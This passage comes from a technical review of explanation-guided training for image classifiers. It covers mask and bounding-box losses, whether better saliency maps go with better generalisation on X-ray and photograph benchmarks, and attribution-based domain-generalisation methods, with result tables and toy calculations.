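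They trained three networks on each of two collections of everyday photographs. Averaged over the six combinations, accuracy was 64.2% with ordinary fine-tuning, 66.9% with the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, 67.3% with swapped backgrounds, 67.6% with blanked backgrounds and 68.6% with the selective penalty. The selective penalty beat both kinds of editing in three combinations, lost to both in two and fell between them in one. So most of the gain came from having the masks, and the older gradient penalty did slightly worse than editing the images. Because the test photographs resemble the training ones, these figures are weak evidence of how the methods perform when the relation between background and label changes.

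Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, are more sceptical of the joint loss. They trained 30 networks in each of many settings with small training sets, and found that the gradient penalty rarely did better than ordinary training. In one setting, networks learned from 100 drawings to tell triangular-headed foxes from round-headed cats, and were then tested on plain triangles and circles. Accuracy was 62.3% with ordinary training, 60.6% with the gradient penalty, and 81.3% with Tao and Shokri's own method.

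One of their explanations is that the gradients of the two loss terms can point in opposite directions, so that the network hardly changes or ends up at a poor compromise. Opposed gradients are normal at a solution that balances two aims, and in the two-feature model with $\lambda = 1$ they cancel exactly there. In a deep network, though, they can also cancel at a point where neither aim is well met. Tao and Shokri's alternative handles the two aims in separate steps. One step trains the whole network on the labels. The next uses a copy of the image in which everything is blanked out except a small area that justifies the label, such as a bird's beak, and adjusts a single extra layer so that the features of the full image come to resemble those of the copy.

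The contrast with Decoy MNIST is smaller than it looks. The difficulty with the drawings was a shortage of data, and there was no planted shortcut for a penalty to remove. Penalising a model for using the wrong evidence does not by itself give it the right evidence. Tao and Shokri add that if the spurious feature is known and removable, deleting it from the training data is simpler than penalising it.

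### Bounding boxes and the energy loss

Annotators take much longer to trace an object's exact outline than to draw a rectangle around it. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) tests how well rectangles work, using two large collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014. A rectangle always includes some background, and how much this matters depends on the loss.

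They compared several losses on the map for a class. Let $M_i$ be 1 inside the box and 0 outside, let $A_i^+$ be the attribution at pixel $i$ with negative values set to zero, and let $\hat{A}_i^+$ be the same map divided by its largest value. The L1 loss and the energy loss are

$$\mathcal{L}_{1} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \big| M_i - \hat{A}_i^+ \big|, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{energy}} = - \frac{\sum_i M_i A_i^+}{\sum_i A_i^+},$$

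where $N$ is the number of pixels. The L1 loss is lowest when the map equals 1 everywhere in the box and 0 everywhere else. The energy loss is lowest when all the positive attribution falls somewhere inside the box.

Suppose a box contains five pixels of bird and five of water, and the attribution map puts equal scores on the bird pixels and nothing elsewhere. The energy loss is then at its minimum, but the L1 loss still counts an error on each water pixel, and training could reduce it by spreading attribution onto the water. Rao and colleagues tested this on photographs that had exact object outlines as well as boxes. For every network they tried, the energy loss kept more of the attribution within the boxes on the object than the L1 loss did.

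The difference between the energy loss and the L1 loss matters most when the boxes are imprecise. When Rao and colleagues enlarged the boxes by up to 50% during training, results with the energy loss hardly changed, while results with the L1 loss got steadily worse. Training also needed few boxes. With boxes on 1% of the PASCAL VOC training images (25 images), the share of positive attribution inside the boxes rose by up to 23 points, while the F1 score, a measure of classification performance, fell by 0.3 points. With boxes on 10% of the images, the results were close to those with boxes on all of them.

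These gains are in the location of the attribution, which is what training optimised. In most configurations, classification got somewhat worse as location improved, as in the two-feature model, because the test photographs have the same typical backgrounds as the training ones. The energy loss also has the weakness that shares had in the bank example, since training can raise the share inside the box by adding attribution there, without reducing the network's use of the background. The loss also doesn't count negative attribution, so it doesn't penalise the network when a forest lowers the score for "waterbird".

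A more direct test used Waterbirds-100, a version of Waterbirds in which every training image shows either a waterbird on water or a landbird on land. Rao and colleagues trained networks to classify either the bird or the background. The two tasks have identical training labels and differ only in the mask, which covers the inside of the box in one case and the outside in the other. They used boxes for 1% of the images. In the table, the worst group is waterbirds on land, and the figures are percentages with the standard deviation over four runs.

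| Training | Bird, worst group | Bird, overall | Background, worst group | Background, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without guidance | 43.4 ± 2.4 | 68.7 ± 0.2 | 56.6 ± 2.4 | 80.1 ± 0.2 |
| Energy loss | 56.1 ± 4.0 | 71.2 ± 0.1 | 62.8 ± 2.1 | 83.6 ± 1.1 |
| L1 loss | 51.1 ± 1.9 | 69.5 ± 0.2 | 58.8 ± 5.0 | 82.2 ± 0.9 |

Without guidance, the worst-group figures add up to 100%, as they must if one network serves both tasks, because each answer that is right for the bird is wrong for the background. The energy loss moved the network towards the bird with one mask and towards the background with the other. No attribution map of the unguided network could have shown which of the two was the intended feature. The improvement is modest, since getting 56.1% of waterbirds on land right is close to chance. The next section discusses how often better maps come with better generalisation.

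Guidance also makes training slower, since computing a pixel-level map takes an additional pass through the network. Rao and colleagues found that penalising the map at an intermediate layer improved the pixel-level map by a similar amount and made training 1.7 times as fast.

### Missing and faulty masks

Ghitu and colleagues tested how well the methods work when only some of the training images have masks. On Decoy MNIST, Cert-R4 kept its worst-group accuracy until no masks were left, and they estimated that about 20% of images need annotation. The accuracy of the original penalty and of interval bounds fell quickly as fewer images had masks.

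That decline is partly due to the experiment's design. As Ghitu and colleagues removed masks, they reduced the weight decay in the same proportion. In an earlier run with fixed weight decay, the accuracy of all the methods that used it hardly changed with the share of masks. They conclude that in much previous work, weight decay may have controlled reliance on the shortcut more than the masks did, or was at least indispensable to the results. Cert-R4 used no weight decay on Decoy MNIST, so its result is the clearest evidence that a penalty on masked gradients can remove a shortcut without weight decay. On a harder dataset of skin images with planted coloured squares, the share of masks mattered more for most methods.

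They also damaged the masks by shrinking them, enlarging them, shifting them slightly or moving them somewhere else. Shrinking had little effect on R4. Enlarging did the most harm, because a larger mask over the shortcut also covers pixels the network needs. Shifted and misplaced masks did harm too, especially when they were big. Ghitu and colleagues advise improving the quality of masks before adding more.

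This advice is consistent with Rao and colleagues' finding that oversized boxes are harmless. Their boxes mark the relevant region, so enlarging them allows attribution to more of the background without penalising anything the network needs. The masks in R4 mark the irrelevant region, so enlarging them penalises attribution to more of the image. In both cases the safer error is to penalise too little. However, a mask that is too lenient leaves part of a shortcut available. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge that if there are several shortcuts, a network that loses one may rely more on the others.

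*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) generates the masks automatically. A language model lists parts and attributes for each class, such as a long beak and wings, and a segmentation model finds them in the image. The method then fine-tunes a vision transformer on 1,500 ImageNet photographs, three from each of 500 classes, with one loss term that rewards attribution on the listed parts and another that penalises it everywhere else. A further term keeps the network's predictions close to what they were. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that standard classifiers tend to get wrong, rose from 16.1% to 26.1%. Classes outside the 500 improved about as much as those included.

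Removing the penalty on attribution outside the listed parts lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A from 24.1% to 19.1%, while removing the reward for attribution on those parts left it at 24.1%. At least on this test, the benefit came from discouraging attribution to the background. Elisha and colleagues also argue that masks of parts work better than masks of the whole object, because accuracy was 26.1% with parts and 24.1% with whole objects. But their accuracy for the same network and method ranges from 24.1% to 27.8% between experiments, so a two-point gap is weak evidence.

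Automatic masks don't have to be drawn by hand, but they still depend on a judgement about what is relevant. Elisha and colleagues consider that water can properly support the recognition of a duck, and their masks can include such surroundings. The workers who labelled features for Singla and Feizi counted the water around a drake as spurious. A penalty based on the first set of masks would let the network use the water, while one based on the second would train it to ignore the water. The better choice depends on whether the network will have to recognise ducks on land, which can't be determined from the masks.

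## Whether a model with a better map generalises better

Guidance assumes that if training moves a network's attribution onto the relevant region, the network should make fewer mistakes in new environments, and that a network that makes few mistakes there should have its attribution on that region. Developers rely on this link between maps and accuracy when they penalise attribution on a background, and auditors rely on it when they take a sensible heatmap as a sign that a classifier will work elsewhere. Guidance raised worst-group accuracy on bird photographs, but these are a favourable case because the bird and the background occupy different pixels.

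### Crosses, hearts and lungs

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) started from the assumption that a model with a better map generalises better, but came to doubt it. They trained ResNet-18 networks on three tasks, each with a spurious feature whose relation to the label reverses between the training and test images.

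- Crosses: the network has to tell whether a synthetic image contains one cross or two. In the 500 training images, a small box sits in the bottom right corner if there are two crosses and in the bottom left if there is one. The test images swap the corners.
- Hearts: the network detects an enlarged heart in X-rays from two collections, PadChest and NIH. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition come from PadChest, and in testing 10% do.
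- Lungs: the network detects pneumonia in X-rays taken either from front to back or from back to front. In training, 90% of the pneumonia cases have one view, and in testing 90% have the other.

The region masks mark the crosses in the first task and boxes around the pneumonia in the last. In the heart task, the mask is a large circle that excludes only the edges of the image, where the two collections differ visibly.

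Besides ordinary training, they tried the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues and four other methods. GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores outside the mask. "Masked" training shuffles the pixels outside the mask and trains on the result. ActDiff shows the network both the full image $x$ and the shuffled copy $x_{\text{masked}}$, and penalises the distance between the internal features $o(\cdot)$ that they produce:

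$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda \, \| o(x_{\text{masked}}) - o(x) \|_2.$$

The adversarial method has the same aim. It trains a second network to predict from the features whether the image was shuffled, and trains the classifier to produce features that make this prediction fail. Neither ActDiff nor the adversarial method uses attribution maps in training, so any change in the resulting models' maps is a by-product.

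Viviano and colleagues scored a map by taking its brightest pixels, as many as the mask contains, and computing their intersection over union (IoU) with the mask. IoU is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover.

On the crosses, the assumption largely held. Networks with ordinary training relied on the box and got a test AUC of 0. Those trained with ActDiff or the adversarial method learned the real task. The two gradient penalties at least stopped the network from relying on the box, though their training was unstable. Across runs, AUC and IoU rose together. Even here, networks with masked training were an exception, because they generalised well while their maps still highlighted the box.

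The results on the X-rays were different. The table shows averages over ten runs on the shifted test sets, including IoU for input-gradient and occlusion maps.

| Training | Hearts, AUC | Hearts, IoU (gradient) | Hearts, IoU (occlusion) | Lungs, AUC | Lungs, IoU (gradient) | Lungs, IoU (occlusion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
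| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

On the heart data, ActDiff and GradMask improved both the AUC and the map, but masked training reached the highest AUC with slightly worse maps by both measures. The AUC gains of 0.03 to 0.07 are about as large as the variation between runs. On the lung data, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while its maps moved away from the pneumonia. GradMask produced the best gradient maps, but its network performed no better than chance. When the heart data had no link between hospital and disease, GradMask still raised the IoU from 0.48 to 0.55, but raised the AUC only from 0.93 to 0.94. Viviano and colleagues found no positive correlation between AUC and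 IoU across the X-ray runs, and concluded that saliency maps are doubtful evidence of whether a model has overfitted.

Their data support a weaker conclusion. If a mask covers a fraction $q$ of the image, the same number of randomly scattered pixels has an expected IoU of about $q/(2-q)$, or 0.05 for a mask that covers a tenth of the image. The IoUs on the lung task are so low that the maps may have barely located the pneumonia in any of the networks, which leaves little variation in IoU to correlate with the AUC. The heart mask is a circle, so a higher IoU there means less attribution at the edges, but not necessarily more on the heart.

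The striking ActDiff result on lungs also has a problem. In an appendix, Viviano and colleagues repeated the search for $\lambda$ over a wider range, and it settled on about $10^{-12}$, with an AUC of 0.71. A penalty that small can hardly have affected training. The search had also chosen a learning rate almost 600 times lower than in ordinary training, which may explain more of the gain than the penalty does. If so, the example still shows that AUC can rise without a better map, but it is weak evidence about guidance. Ross and colleagues' penalty was also tested only weakly, because the search set its $\lambda$ to the lowest value allowed on both X-ray tasks.

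### Causes that have no location

Viviano and colleagues suggest that poor generalisation may not always come from a particular part of the image. A mask does not address spurious features inside the marked region. The direction of an X-ray, for example, changes the appearance of the lungs as well as the shoulders. A network can also learn filters from inside the region that respond to features outside it.

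A mask may help very little. Suppose one hospital's scanner makes every pixel brighter by $\delta$, and each pixel has independent noise with standard deviation $10\,\delta$. Averaging over 5,000 pixels of lung reduces that standard deviation to $0.14\,\delta$, so a network that looks only at the lungs can identify the scanner with an error rate of about 0.02%. This network depends on the hospital as much as one that reads a metal token, even though its attribution lies entirely inside the mask.

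Texture gives similar cases. One can write an image as a sum of waves, from slow changes in brightness (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) describes a search for frequency shortcuts that samples subsets of the frequencies and keeps those that are enough for the model to classify images of a class correctly. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) covers tasks in which fine, repetitive patterns carry the class information. Models there learned from low frequencies although higher ones predicted the label better, and removing the low frequencies improved performance by up to 10% on familiar data and up to 40% on shifted data. A region mask could not have expressed this correction, because each wave extends over the whole image.

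### Gains from feedback on maps

In *Explainable Deep Classification Models for Domain Generalization*, Zunino, Bargal and colleagues (2021) got a more encouraging result with everyday photographs. They trained a ResNet-50 on about 25,000 MS COCO images in ten classes, such as horse and skateboard. Every fifth pass through the data, they computed a Grad-CAM map for the correct class of each image. If the map's peak lay on the object, they kept the network's activations wherever the map was positive. If not, they kept only the activations on the object's outline and set the rest to zero. They then trained the network on the remaining activations.

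They tested the guided network on six kinds of image it had never seen: computer graphics, clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches. Accuracy rose on all six, by a relative 2.56% on average. The guided network averaged about 51%, so the gain is a little over one percentage point. Accuracy on MS COCO was 62.04%, compared with 61.87% without feedback. Crowd workers preferred the guided network's maps on 67% of 1,321 photographs and rated the two networks' maps equal on another 17%.

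Zunino and colleagues' result does not contradict that of Viviano and colleagues, who also found that some of the methods helped under a shift. Viviano and colleagues did not find that larger gains went with better maps, and Zunino and colleagues did not test for this. Zunino and colleagues compared training with and without feedback and found that feedback improved both accuracy and maps, but one improvement need not have caused the other. Zeroing the background activations might help in the way that masked training helped on X-rays, whatever the map looks like afterwards.

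The studies also used different images and different shifts. An object in a photograph has a clear outline and can often be recognised without its background, whereas a scanner or viewing direction affects the whole X-ray. Zunino and colleagues changed the style of the images, while Viviano and colleagues reversed a correlation, which harms a model that relies on a shortcut much more. The measures of map quality differed too. Zunino and colleagues checked whether the map's single brightest point fell on the object, using photographs like the training ones rather than the sketches and paintings where accuracy improved.

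Later results are mixed too. *Divisive Decisions* (2025) used human annotations to train the difference between a network's maps for two classes. This did not improve performance on familiar data, and the only generalisation task it improved was synthetic face detection, where AUC rose from 0.602 to 0.651. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) reports strong results for most pairs of training and test domains, but warns that noisy maps in cluttered scenes can sometimes amplify spurious correlations.

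### Plausible maps and individual errors

The assumption is also applied to single predictions, as when a doctor trusts a diagnosis more if the heatmap lies on the right anatomy. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this with a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer. They trained both on NIH X-rays and applied them to new patients at NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false alarms, so a way to spot them would have been useful.

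They scored each map by its enrichment, the share of attribution inside the chest divided by the share of the image the chest covers. They then used AUC to measure how well enrichment separated correct reports from false alarms. For DenseNet-121, the AUC was 0.484 at NIH, 0.487 at Stanford and 0.618 in Hanoi. The network's confidence separated them better, with AUCs of 0.646, 0.607 and 0.685.

Combining enrichment with confidence did not help. At NIH, reports with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong after adjusting for confidence, so a detector fitted there gave enrichment a small negative weight. In Hanoi, such reports were more often right, and adding enrichment to the detector lowered its AUC by 0.023. Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of this reversal to the mix of findings at each site, because within a single finding, enrichment was close to chance at both hospitals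 in separating right from wrong reports. Strong evidence for a disease usually lies in the chest whether or not the patient has the disease, so a false alarm can have a plausible map.

### When the background helps

A mask can also exclude pixels that the network needs. Parmar, Saab and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization*, trained networks to detect a collapsed lung and tested them on four sets of X-rays from other hospitals or older patients. When the masks marked only the abnormality, the average AUC was 6.9 points (out of 100) lower with ActDiff than with ordinary training, and about 1.3 points lower with Ross and colleagues' penalty.

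Eye-tracking of a radiologist suggested that experts look at most of the lung area, and a radiologist confirmed that the outer part of the lungs matters most, so Parmar and colleagues drew new masks around that part. ActDiff's average rose by 6.3 points but stayed half a point below ordinary training. The two methods beat ordinary training only when the researchers also enlarged the training set from under 1,200 images to 8,540, and then by 1.35 points on average. That result comes from three runs, and several of the differences are within the margin of error. The wider masks may also let the model use chest tubes as a shortcut again, because the tubes run through the same area.

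Whether the background helps depends on the test environment. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) compares networks trained on images cropped to the object with networks that saw the whole image. On Spawrious, a synthetic set of dog pictures whose backgrounds change at test time, cropping raised accuracy from 37.9% to 94.3%. On photographs of fungi, it lowered accuracy from 47.6% to 45.0%, plausibly because many species grow in particular surroundings, though the fungus was also harder to find in the picture. Choosing between the two networks' predictions by confidence gave 83.0% on the dogs and 48.2% on the fungi.

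A spurious feature can even be the best evidence available. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) gives the example of a match whose flame is so bright that the stick is invisible. A network that ignored the flame because it is not part of the matchstick would have nothing else to identify the match by. Zunino and colleagues likewise warn that applying their feedback at every step would discard context completely and hurt accuracy in both old and new domains.

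### Measuring reliance with noise

Adding noise to a region and measuring the loss of accuracy tests reliance without a map. Singla and Feizi did this for the core and spurious regions of Salient ImageNet, but accuracy losses are hard to compare between networks, because some tolerate noise better than others everywhere. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, correct for this. Let $a_{fg}$ be the accuracy with noise on the object (the foreground), $a_{bg}$ the accuracy with noise on the background, and $\bar{a}$ their mean. Relative foreground sensitivity is

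$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2 \min(\bar{a},\, 1 - \bar{a})}.$$

RFS divides the gap by the largest gap possible for the same mean accuracy, so it lies between −1 and 1. A network with accuracies of 90% and 70% has an RFS of 0.5, while one with 60% and 40% has an RFS of 0.2, although the gap is 20 points in both.

Moayeri and colleagues collected outlines of the objects in about 26,000 ImageNet photographs and tested many networks, all with at least 90% accuracy on clean images. RFS differed widely between the networks, but their Grad-CAM maps overlapped the objects to a similar degree on average, so comparing the maps would not have revealed the difference. A map divides up the score for an intact image, so two networks with the same map can react differently when one region becomes unreadable, as in the earlier example of the tag and the lungs.

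Singla and colleagues applied the same formula to core regions and called the result relative core sensitivity (RCS). They extended the masks of Salient ImageNet to all 1,000 classes and tested 42 networks. Two of these differed by 0.37 points in ordinary accuracy but by 9.23 points in core accuracy (accuracy when noise is added outside the core region). The team also trained ResNet-50 networks to rely on core features.

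| Training | Clean accuracy | Core accuracy | Accuracy with noise on the core | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.4% | 52.0% | 12.1% | 0.62 |
| Noise outside the core | 73.7% | 59.2% | 11.5% | 0.69 |
| Gradient penalty outside the core | 75.1% | 54.4% | 12.4% | 0.63 |
| Both | 75.0% | 63.9% | 9.0% | 0.76 |

The gradient penalty alone barely changed RCS. Training with noise had a larger effect, but part of that gain may come from the test using the same kind of noise.

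Convolutional networks averaged an RCS of 0.41 and transformers 0.23, but in Moayeri and colleagues' tests transformers relied more on the object as the noise grew stronger. The two studies used different classes, masks and noise levels, so a ranking of architectures may not carry over from one to the other. Both found that adversarial training makes ResNets rely more on the background. Neither measure shows whether a feature is invariant, because noise on the sea around a whale would lower accuracy, and so would noise on a misleading background.

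### Checks for a guidance study

To show that guidance improves generalisation, a study needs to choose $\lambda$ and run the final test on data where the spurious relation differs from that in training. Viviano and colleagues repeated their experiment with validation images that had the same skew as the training images. On the heart task, the ordinarily trained model then scored 0.96 in validation and 0.64 on the shifted test set, while GradMask scored 0.98 and 0.74. They therefore recommend drawing validation images from a different environment, which does not require knowing what the spurious feature is. Their main experiments used the same reversal for validation and testing, so testing in a third environment would be stricter.

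The study should also change the suspected feature and record how the network responds. Accuracy should not drop as long as the relevant region stays intact. For a cause that has no location in the image, such as the direction of an X-ray, the study could compare predictions on both views of the same patient.

Finally, a study that reports better maps should compute them with an attribution method that training did not optimise, preferably one that works differently, such as occlusion when training used a gradient penalty. On the lung task, GradMask raised the IoU of gradient maps from 0.10 to 0.17, while the IoU of occlusion maps stayed at 0.08. The gradient maps alone would have shown a 70% improvement, although the network ranked patients no better than chance.

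## Guidance and correction without region annotations

Region masks take time to annotate, and they cannot mark a shortcut that has no location, such as the staining of a tissue sample. Several methods train or repair a network without masks, but they still need other information to separate spurious features from invariant ones. This information comes from multiple training environments, the network's own attribution maps, labels for the spurious feature, or a teacher who judges altered images.

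### Agreement between environments

Domain generalisation means training a network on several environments so that it works in one it has never seen. Researchers often measure progress with DomainBed, a benchmark that holds out each environment of a dataset in turn and tunes every method by the same random search. One of its datasets, PACS, has 9,991 images of seven classes in four styles (photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches). Carefully tuned ordinary training is competitive with most specialised methods on DomainBed, so small gains there should be interpreted with caution.

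One might expect a network that uses the same evidence in every environment to produce similar attribution maps across them. Schmidt (2021) tried to enforce this for Grad-CAM maps in *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification*. A second network learns to predict an image's environment from its map, while the classifier learns to label the image correctly and make that prediction fail. With a ResNet-50 on PACS, this reached 83.2% accuracy on the held-out environments, compared with 85.5% for ordinary training. Adding the same loss term to DivCAM, a method that hides parts of the image's representation, lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 84.0%.

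One possible reason is that a Grad-CAM map records positions, so it cannot separate an animal's outline from its fur. Conversely, a network that uses the beak in every environment will produce different maps if the birds appear in different corners of the image.

Comparing internal features avoids the problem of position. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalization via Rationale Invariance*, start from the last layer of a network, which computes the score of class $k$ as $\sum_j W_{jk} z_j$, where $z_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ and $W_{jk}$ its weight. They collect the individual contributions in a matrix with the entries

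$$R_{jk} = W_{jk}\, z_j,$$

and call it the rationale for the decision. This is gradient times input, computed on the last layer's features instead of the pixels. Training then pulls each image's matrix $R_n$ towards the average matrix $\bar{R}$ of its class:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_n \Big( \ell\big(f(x_n), y_n\big) + \alpha \, \big\| R_n - \bar{R}_{y_n} \big\|^2 \Big).$$

Averaging over the whole training set at every step would take too much computation, so the method keeps a running average for each class.

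On five DomainBed datasets with a ResNet-18, average accuracy rose from 58.1% with ordinary training to 60.3%. The largest gain, from 38.8% to 43.7%, was on wildlife photographs where each environment is a camera location. Accuracy was almost unchanged on VLCS, which combines four photograph collections (75.8% to 75.9%).

Despite the name, the algorithm does not use information about which environment an image came from. It discourages any feature whose contribution varies within a class, and the two-feature model shows why this differs from invariance. Suppose that 90% of the training data come from environment A and 10% from environment B, where the relation between $x_2$ and the class is reversed. Within a class, $x_1$ then has a variance of 1 and $x_2$ of 0.61, and the penalty adds $\alpha(w_1^2 + 0.61\, w_2^2)$ to the average squared error. This shrinks both weights by the same factor.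 A penalty on the squared difference between the two environments' average contributions for a class would affect only the spurious feature. That difference is zero for $x_1$ and $2w_2$ for $x_2$, so the penalty is $4\lambda w_2^2$.

| Training on 90% A and 10% B | $w_1$, $w_2$ | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.33, 0.43 | 97.3% | 39.7% |
| Penalty on variation within a class, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.25, 0.32 | 97.3% | 39.7% |
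| Penalty on the difference between environments, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.47, 0.08 | 87.9% | 79.5% |

The calculation holds the features fixed, but a deep network also changes its features during training, so the class-average penalty can do more in a deep network than in the calculation. Still, some of the measured gain seems to come from shrinkage alone. On three of the datasets, ordinary training averaged 58.6% and rationale invariance 60.7%. Replacing every class average with zero, which only penalises large contributions, gave 59.7%.

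Training can also compare the gradients of the loss with respect to the network's parameters across environments. AND-mask blocks a parameter's update if too many of its gradient signs conflict, and SAND-mask replaces this all-or-nothing rule with a continuous one. In the two-feature model, starting from weights of zero, environments A and B both push $w_1$ up, but A pushes $w_2$ up and B pushes it down with equal force. If the rule blocks the update of $w_2$, then $w_2$ stays at zero while $w_1$ climbs to 0.5, which gives 84.1% accuracy in both environments. These gradients measure how the loss responds to the weights, so they don't produce a map over the pixels. Neither method beat ordinary training on DomainBed, where SAND-mask averaged 75.9%, AND-mask 76.0% and ordinary training 76.5% over three datasets with a ResNet-50.

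### A language model in place of the annotator

*TIDE*, by Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, is for developers who have only one training environment. It replaces the human annotator with two generative models. GPT-3.5, a language model, lists distinctive parts for each class, such as whiskers, ears and eyes for a cat. A diffusion model, which generates images from text, then draws one example per class from a prompt that names those parts. Its internal attention shows which pixels belong to which word. The diffusion model also represents similar parts similarly across images, so the method can match the whiskers in the drawing to those in a real photograph. This gives a map $G^k$ for every part $k$ of every training image.

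The main loss pushes the network's own Grad-CAM map for a part, $S^k$, towards this one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{|K_c|} \sum_{k \in K_c} \big\| S^k - G^k \big\|^2,$$

where $K_c$ is the set of parts that matter for class $c$. A further term asks that the features for eyes stay similar when the image's style changes and stay different from the features for, say, feathers. The style changes come from altering the training images, since there is no second environment to compare with.

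Agarwal and colleagues choose $K_c$ by training an ordinary classifier on the same environment and keeping only the parts that its Grad-CAM maps cover well on average. For example, if a map has a value of 0.6 on half of a part's pixels and zero on the rest, the map's overlap with that part is 0.3. This filter could fail where the method is needed most. If the classifier recognises waterbirds by the water, its maps will have little attribution on beaks and wings, and the filter would discard those parts.

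The network also stores an average feature vector for each part and uses it to check its predictions. Suppose it classifies a person as a guitar. If the features it finds for strings and knobs are too far from the stored averages, it masks the region that supported the prediction and classifies the rest of the image. It repeats this until the parts match or it reaches a limit. It reportedly improves on earlier methods by an average of 12% across four benchmarks. As with the automatic masks of Elisha and colleagues, the outside information is a language model's output about what belongs to a class, so it identifies core features, which may or may not be invariant.

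### Hiding what the network already uses

Another family of methods uses only the network's own maps. If a network relies too much on one feature, hiding that feature during training should force it to learn others. COLUMBUS, which Frikha, Krompaß and Tresp (2021), in *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption*, introduced, works like this:

1. Pick a batch of images and a level of the network, either the input pixels or the output of one of its blocks.
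2. Compute an attribution map at that level, with the gradient or with a finer-grained version of Grad-CAM chosen at random.
3. Corrupt the $p$% of values with the highest attribution. Pixels become black, random, blurred or slightly altered in the direction that raises the loss, and internal activations become zero.
4. Train on the corrupted batch.

The percentage $p$ starts at zero, so that the network can learn features before losing them, and rises during the first half of training. If the network forgets a feature, that feature's attribution falls, so the method stops hiding it and the network can learn it again. Frikha and colleagues argue that hiding pixels matters because a network that loses only its internal detector for an elephant's trunk can build a new one from the same pixels.

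Schmidt's DivCAM hides features only at the last convolutional layer, at the positions where the Grad-CAM map for the correct class is highest. In one example, a network first recognised giraffes by the neck and later also used the overall shape and the torso. Hiding the top region in every image gave relatively poor results because the network could not learn the useful features. DivCAM therefore hides that region only in images that the network already classifies with high confidence, and the best version hides it more often as training goes on.

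The table collects the DomainBed averages. Each row has its own baseline because the studies used different networks and datasets.

| Method | Network | Datasets | Ordinary training | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale invariance | ResNet-18 | 5 | 58.1% | 60.3% |
| SAND-mask | ResNet-50 | 3 | 76.5% | 75.9% |
| DivCAM | ResNet-50 | 5 | 63.3% | 63.4% |
| COLUMBUS | ResNet-50 | 3 | 76.5% | 78.1% |

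DivCAM performs about as well as ordinary training in DomainBed. Outside DomainBed, with its own tuning, it reached 84.1% accuracy on PACS, compared with a published baseline of 79.1%. Schmidt says that tuning the learning rate schedule often helped more than choosing a better algorithm.

COLUMBUS does better, but it also contains a term that makes the average and covariance of the internal features similar across environments. CORAL, a method that aligns covariances without hiding anything, averaged 77.9% in the published results and 76.9% when Frikha and colleagues reran it. Hiding may therefore account for less than COLUMBUS's full 1.6-point gain over ordinary training. COLUMBUS also tied for the highest accuracy on new images from the training environments, with 89.1% against 88.5% for ordinary training, which suggests that it learns more features of every kind.

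Hiding one feature to make the network learn others helps only if those others are better than the hidden one. In the two-feature model, ordinary training in environment A puts most of the weight on $x_2$, so a hiding method would remove $x_2$ from some of the training examples. Environment A gives no information about which of the two features will reverse in environment B, and the table covers both cases.

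| Training in A | $w_1$, $w_2$ | Accuracy in A | In B, if $x_2$ reverses | In B, if $x_1$ reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 0.17, 0.67 | 98.7% | 9.0% | 91.0% |
| $x_2$ set to zero half the time | 0.38, 0.50 | 97.4% | 39.1% | 60.9% |
| $x_2$ always zero | 0.50, 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 15.9% |

Hiding $x_2$ half the time gains 30 points if $x_2$ is spurious and loses 30 if it is invariant. The method therefore assumes that the feature the network relies on most is spurious. Hermann and colleagues found that networks over-rely on features that are easy to extract, which gives some reason to make this assumption, but their finding does not apply to a network that already uses the object.

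The size of the hidden region also matters. COLUMBUS tries maximum sizes between 20% and 50% of the pixels. In Achara and colleagues' Waterbirds images, the bird covers 13.4% of the picture on average. If a network recognises the bird, hiding a fifth of the pixels could cover all of it and leave only the background as evidence for the label. The risk is smaller on PACS, because an animal that loses its trunk or neck still has legs and an outline, and many of the sketches have no background for the network to use instead.

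*Decompose-and-Compose* (2024) recombines parts of images, and *AIM* (2025) learns masks without mask labels. Recombining can produce an image that breaks a correlation, such as a waterbird in a forest. But the new image needs a label, and giving it the bird's label assumes that the bird is the intended feature. The two tasks on Waterbirds-100 showed that the network's own maps cannot determine which feature is intended.

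### A direction for the spurious feature inside the network

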